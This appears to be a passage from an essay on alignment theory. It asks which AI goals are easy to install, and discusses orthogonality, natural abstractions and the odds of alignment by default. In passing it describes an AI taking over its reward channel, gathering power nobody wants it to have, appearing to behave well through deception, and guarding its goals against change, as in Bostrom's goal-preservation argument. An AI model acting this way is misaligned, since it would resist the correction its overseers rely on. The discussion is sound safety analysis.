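The third premise may be true, at least for cues that code can compute directly from a camera. But it doesn't follow that few goals are easy to install, because a goal can combine several concepts. If ten concepts qualify, and a goal can favour, oppose or ignore each one, there are $3^{10} - 1 = 59{,}048$ possible goals, even without varying the weight each concept gets.

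The philosopher Steve Petersen similarly proposes, in *Machines learning values* (2020), combining simpler values in the right blend to build a complex value that a machine can learn. His earlier paper *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) suggests that evolution did roughly this. People reproduce, on average, because eating, mating and so on each bring their own reward. It might also be harder for a system to cheat many reward signals at once than to cheat one.

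Still, none of the 59,048 goals could refer to anything that the ten concepts leave out. If the ten include trees and faces but nothing related to suffering, no choice of weights will produce a goal about suffering. The argument therefore shows that programmers have few concepts to build goals from, which is a weaker conclusion than the one in its last line.

### Five goals in order of difficulty

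The table ranks five goals by what programmers would need in order to install them in a system that learns its own world model. The order is a judgement, and it assumes that the system doesn't learn a human language.

| Goal | What programmers must supply | What the system must learn | A likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a sensor | The address of an input channel | No particular concept | The agent takes over the channel |
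| Empowerment | A formula and a choice of which states count | What its actions lead to | The agent gathers power that nobody wants it to have |
| Trees | A cue, and a way to exclude lookalikes | A concept of trees | Plastic trees |
| Paperclips | A cue, and a decision about what counts | A concept of paperclips, perhaps including their use | Clips too small to hold paper |
| Human flourishing | A cue nobody has found, and an answer to what flourishing is | Concepts of people, their feelings and their interests | People who only appear to flourish |

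The largest step is probably from empowerment to trees. Programmers can compute the first two goals from parts of the system whose format they know, but for trees they need a pointer into a model they haven't seen. The step to human flourishing is also large, because people disagree about what flourishing is. Trees and paperclips are close enough that they could change places.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom claims that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. His examples of simple goals are counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi, and maximising the number of paperclips. All three are short in English but not equally easy to hardcode. A program can check digits of pi by arithmetic, so that goal belongs near the top of the table. Counting the sand requires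 pointers to sand and to one particular island.

Bostrom's comparison still looks right for human-like values, which are at the bottom of the table. But a short English description is a poor guide to the rest of the order, because the programmers' code doesn't come with English speakers' concepts.

### Whether "paperclip" is an easy target

Petersen argues that even the goal of maximising paperclips would be very difficult to program explicitly. The programmers would have to decide whether staples count, and whether to include clips that are only 20 nanometres long, so flimsy that they would snap at once, or present only in a computer simulation. Scanning a sample clip and asking for more things like it doesn't settle this, because the programmers would still have to specify which similarities matter, such as its shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

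The boundaries of the concept "tree" are also unclear. This matters when a planner searches for extreme cases, but a cue can still select the concept, just as a chick's cue for hens works well without settling every borderline case.

By that standard, paperclips might be easier than trees. Factories make them to nearly the same shape, so a simple template would match most of them, while an elm in leaf looks unlike a bare larch. But the system has to see some paperclips. A camera in a park would record thousands of trees and perhaps one paperclip, while a camera in an office might record the reverse.

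It is less clear which concept the cue would select. "Wire bent into this shape" and "a thing people use to hold paper together" describe the same objects on every desk. A learner that knew nothing about people could form the first concept from a box of clips, but the second requires it to understand what people do with paper. In the case that worries Petersen, the AI has turned all the paper and all the people into clips. These clips still count as paperclips under the first concept but arguably not under the second, and he notes that an AI with a goal built on the second concept would be considerably less threatening.

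Petersen concedes that programmers might avoid his questions by specifying one kind of clip exactly, with its alloy, its shape and a range of sizes. He thinks an AI that maximised the number of these clips could then be a serious danger. A precise specification settles which clip the programmers mean, but it doesn't connect alloys and millimetres to a list of 4,096 unlabelled numbers. The diamond example had the same problem.

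### Knowledge and options

The easiest goals in the table are neither human-like nor paperclip-like. Jacob Cannell came to a similar view in an online discussion of brain-like AI. He thought the danger came from utility functions that are simple and easy to specify, rather than from paperclip maximisers. His examples were maximising knowledge and maximising future freedom of action, which is close to empowerment. He expected an AI with too simple a goal to resemble a sociopath.

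Cannell considered a paperclip maximiser unlikely to arise by accident, because "paperclip" is a relatively complex thing to value. He thought building one seems easy only when people imagine typing the goal in directly. But because evolution produced humans who roughly follow the goal "be fruitful and multiply", he thought people could probably train an AI to multiply paperclips.

Agents with other goals would also want knowledge and freedom of action. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, meaning that an agent usually has reason to stay in existence and gather whatever will help it, whatever it ultimately wants. An agent that wants trees has reason to seek money and land, but it will eventually use them to get trees, while an agent that wants only to keep its options open has no such reason to use them up. Even with nothing like a paperclip in the code, Cannell's easy goals would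 therefore produce much of the behaviour that people fear from a paperclip maximiser.

This counts against an argument Petersen makes about complex goals. If programmers can't write a complex goal in advance, the AI has to learn it. But learning requires a standard for judging success, and that standard would seem to be the AI's real goal. Petersen replies that the AI could refine a vague goal by making its beliefs and aims cohere. It would notice that there is no sharp line between its future selves and its other successors, or between itself and its designers. It would then try to make its goal cohere with theirs, and eventually with everyone's, which he thinks is close to ethical reasoning. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligent AI would automatically be ethical for this reason.

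Petersen makes an exception for goals so simple that the AI doesn't need to learn them. If Cannell is right, these are the goals programmers can install most easily, so the exception may cover the cases that matter most. He is inclined to doubt that a simple reward signal could support a genuine mind, but he doesn't rely on this doubt.

### How orthogonality fits with unequal difficulty

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, though people sometimes take it to mean that every goal is equally likely or equally easy to install. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. He also claims that simple goals are easier to build, which would contradict the thesis if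 it meant that all goals were equally easy to install.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that the thesis requires at least one possible agent for each goal, but doesn't require every agent design to work with every goal. For example, AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time and program length, can care only about functions of its sensory data.

In the strong form of the thesis, an agent faces no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve its goal. Arbital imagines aliens who offer us a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as good at making them.

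The thought experiment makes a good case that paperclips are easy to pursue, but it skips the programmers' problem of pointing the goal at the right concept. When the aliens arrive, we already have a concept of paperclips and understand the word they use for it. If they made the same offer for a pattern only they could recognise, we would have to find out what it was before we could make any. The strong form could therefore be true even if some goals are far harder to install than others.

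Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts the strong form of orthogonality. In the discussion attached to the entry, he suggests that a system may need to build its goal into many of its medium-sized decisions, which would make complex goals slightly more work to pursue. Redirecting methods that work on sensory goals towards other goals might also take some extra work. He thinks orthogonality is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

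Christiano doesn't think a small loss of efficiency would be a catastrophe. In his toy model, two projects race to build the dominant AI, and each project's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. If one of them is 5% less productive because its AI has a more complex goal, its chance of winning falls only from 50% to about 48%.

Whether orthogonality holds in practice also depends on how a system is built. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, distinguishes the ability to design an AI for any goal from the ability to change its goal while it is running. Changing the goal is easy if the world model, planner and reward function are separate parts, because designers can replace only the reward function. But Millidge argues that this flexibility takes a lot of computation, because the system has to plan every action from scratch. Designers therefore often train systems to remember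 what tends to work, but what they remember may be useless for a different goal.

Suppose the park's AI faces 1,000 kinds of situation and stores the best action for each. It needs 1,000 entries for the goal of growing trees, and 50,000 if it has to be ready for any of 50 goals. Similarly, a system trained only to maximise the number of trees can save capacity by learning nothing about benches, but it would then be hard to give it a goal about benches.

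Millidge's point implies that if designers reuse a trained system, the easiest new goals to install will be those that need similar skills and knowledge to the old one, even if another goal has a better cue. Natural abstractions may still have an advantage, because a concept useful for many tasks is more likely to survive training on any one of them.

### Whether human values are a natural target

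Human flourishing is at the bottom of the table partly because nobody has a cue for it. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth considers the more hopeful possibility that a network that learns to predict the world might form a fairly simple internal representation of human values. He gives this about a 70% chance. He thinks "human" is a natural abstraction like "tree", and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns.

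Designers would next train the system on some kind of data about what people want. The data would contain mistakes, and normally a system might learn to reproduce them. But a system that already represents human values can do well just by using that representation. Wentworth hopes the data would be good enough for training to find that representation, but too poor for the system to work out how people actually produced the data. He admits there may be no amount of data that meets both conditions.

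An example with invented numbers shows how bad data could help. Suppose people label possible futures as good or bad, and the system prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits, counting both the rule and the corrections for labels the rule gets wrong. It has two candidate rules:

- "Futures that fit human values" takes 10 bits, because the system already represents human values. It gets 1% of labels wrong, because painted screens and similar tricks fool the people doing the labelling. Corrections cost $H(0.01)$, or about 0.081 bits per label.
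- "Futures that people would label good" takes 500 bits, because the system has to model the labelling process. It needs no corrections.

The first rule is shorter as long as $10 + 0.081N < 500$, where $N$ is the number of labels, which holds up to about 6,000 labels. Now suppose people also get a random 10% of labels wrong through carelessness. Neither rule can predict these mistakes, and they partly hide the systematic ones. This shrinks the second rule's advantage to about 0.025 bits per label, so the first rule stays shorter up to about 20,000 labels.

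The random mistakes extend the range in which the system uses human values, as Wentworth suggests, but the system still eventually ends up using the second rule, ARC's human simulator. The example also assumes that pointing to human values takes only 10 bits and that no other short rule fits the labels.

Wentworth gives the training step a 10–20% chance of success if the representation exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it does gives 7–14%, and he puts the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He most expects it to fail through deception, which needn't be intentional. If people try different training methods and keep the AIs that seem to behave well, they will also select for AIs that are good at appearing to behave well. He thinks success would be close to a best case, because the AI would pursue a basically correct model of human values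 and could help design its successors. However, nobody could be certain that the training had succeeded.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about shared concepts. In 2022 he described AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, took this to mean that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find that an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own mind.

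Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and an AI that doesn't experience anything like effort might not have the concept. He thinks human values are heavily reflective too. If he is right, finding that networks and people share a concept of trees is only weak evidence that they share a concept of flourishing.

Wentworth suggests that an AI might still form a concept of what is easy for people to understand, because it would help the AI predict people. He wouldn't expect the AI to use the concept in its own thinking as people do. For a goal, it may be enough that the concept exists somewhere in the world model. But Yudkowsky separately doubts that current machine learning can reliably point an AI at any intended target, even one the AI represents well.

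Vanessa Kosoy regards human values as a complicated accident of evolution, but thinks "agent" and "values" are natural concepts that a mathematical theory could define precisely. Programmers could then hardcode "find this agent and what it values" without describing the values themselves. PreDCA, her proposal for identifying an AI's operator, attempts this. With a good definition, human flourishing might become easier to specify as a goal, since programmers would need a pointer to people but not to each thing people care about.

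One critic replied that people may be too incoherent for this to work. The critic argued that finding every goal in a cat's brain wouldn't tell you what a cat's utopia would be, or whether the cat should become more intelligent first. Kosoy answered that if somebody's preferences are only roughly defined, an AI only has to learn them roughly. The critic disagreed, because people also have preferences about how to resolve their own conflicts, and getting those wrong could matter a great deal.

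The critic also pointed out that it is much harder to get a natural concept into an AI's goals than into its beliefs. Naturalness helps mainly if the method for installing the goal relies on the concept being in the world model. Readouts and Byrnes's predictors rely on this, but a reward from a sensor doesn't.

### If the system learns a human language

Language is the most serious problem for the claim that few concepts are easy to select. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) discusses the idea that learning a language means learning its ontology. If so, a system that has learned English has concepts of paperclips and people whether or not these are natural abstractions.

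Words can also act as cues. Programmers can put the string "keep the trees alive" in their code before training starts. It means nothing to the untrained system, but training on English text can give it a meaning. English has short cues for tens of thousands of concepts, and a speaker can combine them to describe new ones. For example, five words are enough to describe "trees planted on a Tuesday", a concept that had neither advantage in the earlier table.

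In systems that learn language, the concepts of trees and paperclips are almost equally easy to select. Human flourishing remains harder because the phrase means whatever English speakers use it to mean, and they disagree. Naming a concept also doesn't ensure that the system will pursue it.

One reader of Millidge suggested that language models have their own limited kind of orthogonality. The reader's reasoning was that they learn to predict text by and about people, so they can pursue almost any goal that a person would plausibly have. This would make human-like goals easier to install in them than other goals, whereas Bostrom expected such goals to be harder to install. The reader thought heavy training on outcomes might weaken the effect. Another commenter expected that it would be easy to get a chatbot to value banter and hard to get it to seek power, and that the reverse would be true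 of an agent trained to win long games.

### Easy to select, dangerous to pursue

Even if some goals are privileged, designers wouldn't necessarily want to use them, because how easily code can select a concept is no guide to what happens when a powerful planner maximises it. An AI that valued trees and never mistook plastic ones for real ones might still plant trees on farmland that people need.

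Giving an AI some concern for people may not be enough. Cannell warns that it could care about too few people. If it cared only about its creator, it might behave oddly once the creator died.

Another participant in the discussion with Cannell questioned whether an AI needs the full range of human values, which includes traits such as ambition, paranoia and tribal loyalty that help make people dangerous to one another. A system with a narrow task and a working off switch might be easier to build and safer, much as setting speed limits is easier than making very fast cars safe. A park AI that waters trees on a fixed list could do useful work without any concept of flourishing. Cannell worried that people would want agents that do much more than this.

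A simple or alien goal also makes an AI harder to predict. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the less human-like an AI's motivations are, the harder it is for people to foresee how they will apply in a new case. The essay separates this concern from the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote. An alien motivation may do little harm if people can test the AI in situations like the ones where they will use it, but it becomes more of a problem when the first important test is also the first real use.

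### Goals that training chooses

So far we have assumed that programmers choose the goal, but training may produce one that nobody wrote. Yudkowsky's main example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who don't explicitly pursue this. If AI training works the same way, the goals it tends to produce matter more than the goals that are easy to write.

Kosoy replies that the comparison depends on the design. If a system learns a world model and uses a separate planner to search for good plans, the planner can apply the programmers' goal in new situations too, provided that the world model is accurate there. Millidge thinks designers can freely replace the goal in this kind of system. The idea of a privileged goal therefore fits systems with separate planners better than systems in which training has blended the goal with everything else.

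In 2024 Richard Ngo set out a case that highly intelligent AIs would tend towards very simple goals. He presented it as a version of an argument by Yudkowsky, and didn't claim to endorse it. The argument is that AIs represent the world in a more compressed form as they become more intelligent, and if this applies to their goals as well, the goals will become simpler. The simplest goals, on this argument, resemble filling the universe with copies of some tiny pattern that means nothing to people, such as a molecular squiggle. Ngo also argued that the process would probably not stop at a moderately simple goal.

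Commenters objected that how simple a goal is depends on the ontology. If an AI's model describes only atoms, "make this squiggle" might take 200 bits to state and "keep trees healthy" a million (these figures and those below are invented). If the model has concepts of trees and health, the tree goal might take 40 bits and the squiggle still 200, so pressure towards simplicity would favour the tree goal. If compression leads AIs to use natural abstractions, Ngo's first step could make goals built on them more likely.

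Another objection is that efficient concepts don't have to produce simple goals. A goal can be a function that scores features of the AI's world model. The AI could describe each scene with only a few features and still have a long list of preferences about them. Ngo would need to give a further reason why the scoring function would become simpler too.

A third commenter accepted the pressure towards simplicity but expected a different result. If the AI's most basic concepts are about algorithms and mathematics, its simplest goals may be too. It would then fill the universe with computers instead of squiggles, which would be no better for people.

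Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent has reason to resist such changes. An agent that wants healthy trees can expect fewer of them if its future self wants squiggles, so it should try to keep its present goal. He allows an exception for parts of a goal that take more storage than their likely usefulness justifies. An agent might delete a clause about bonsai if it never expects to see one. But an agent can protect its goal only once it can understand what training is doing to it, and by then the goal may no longer be the one its designers chose.
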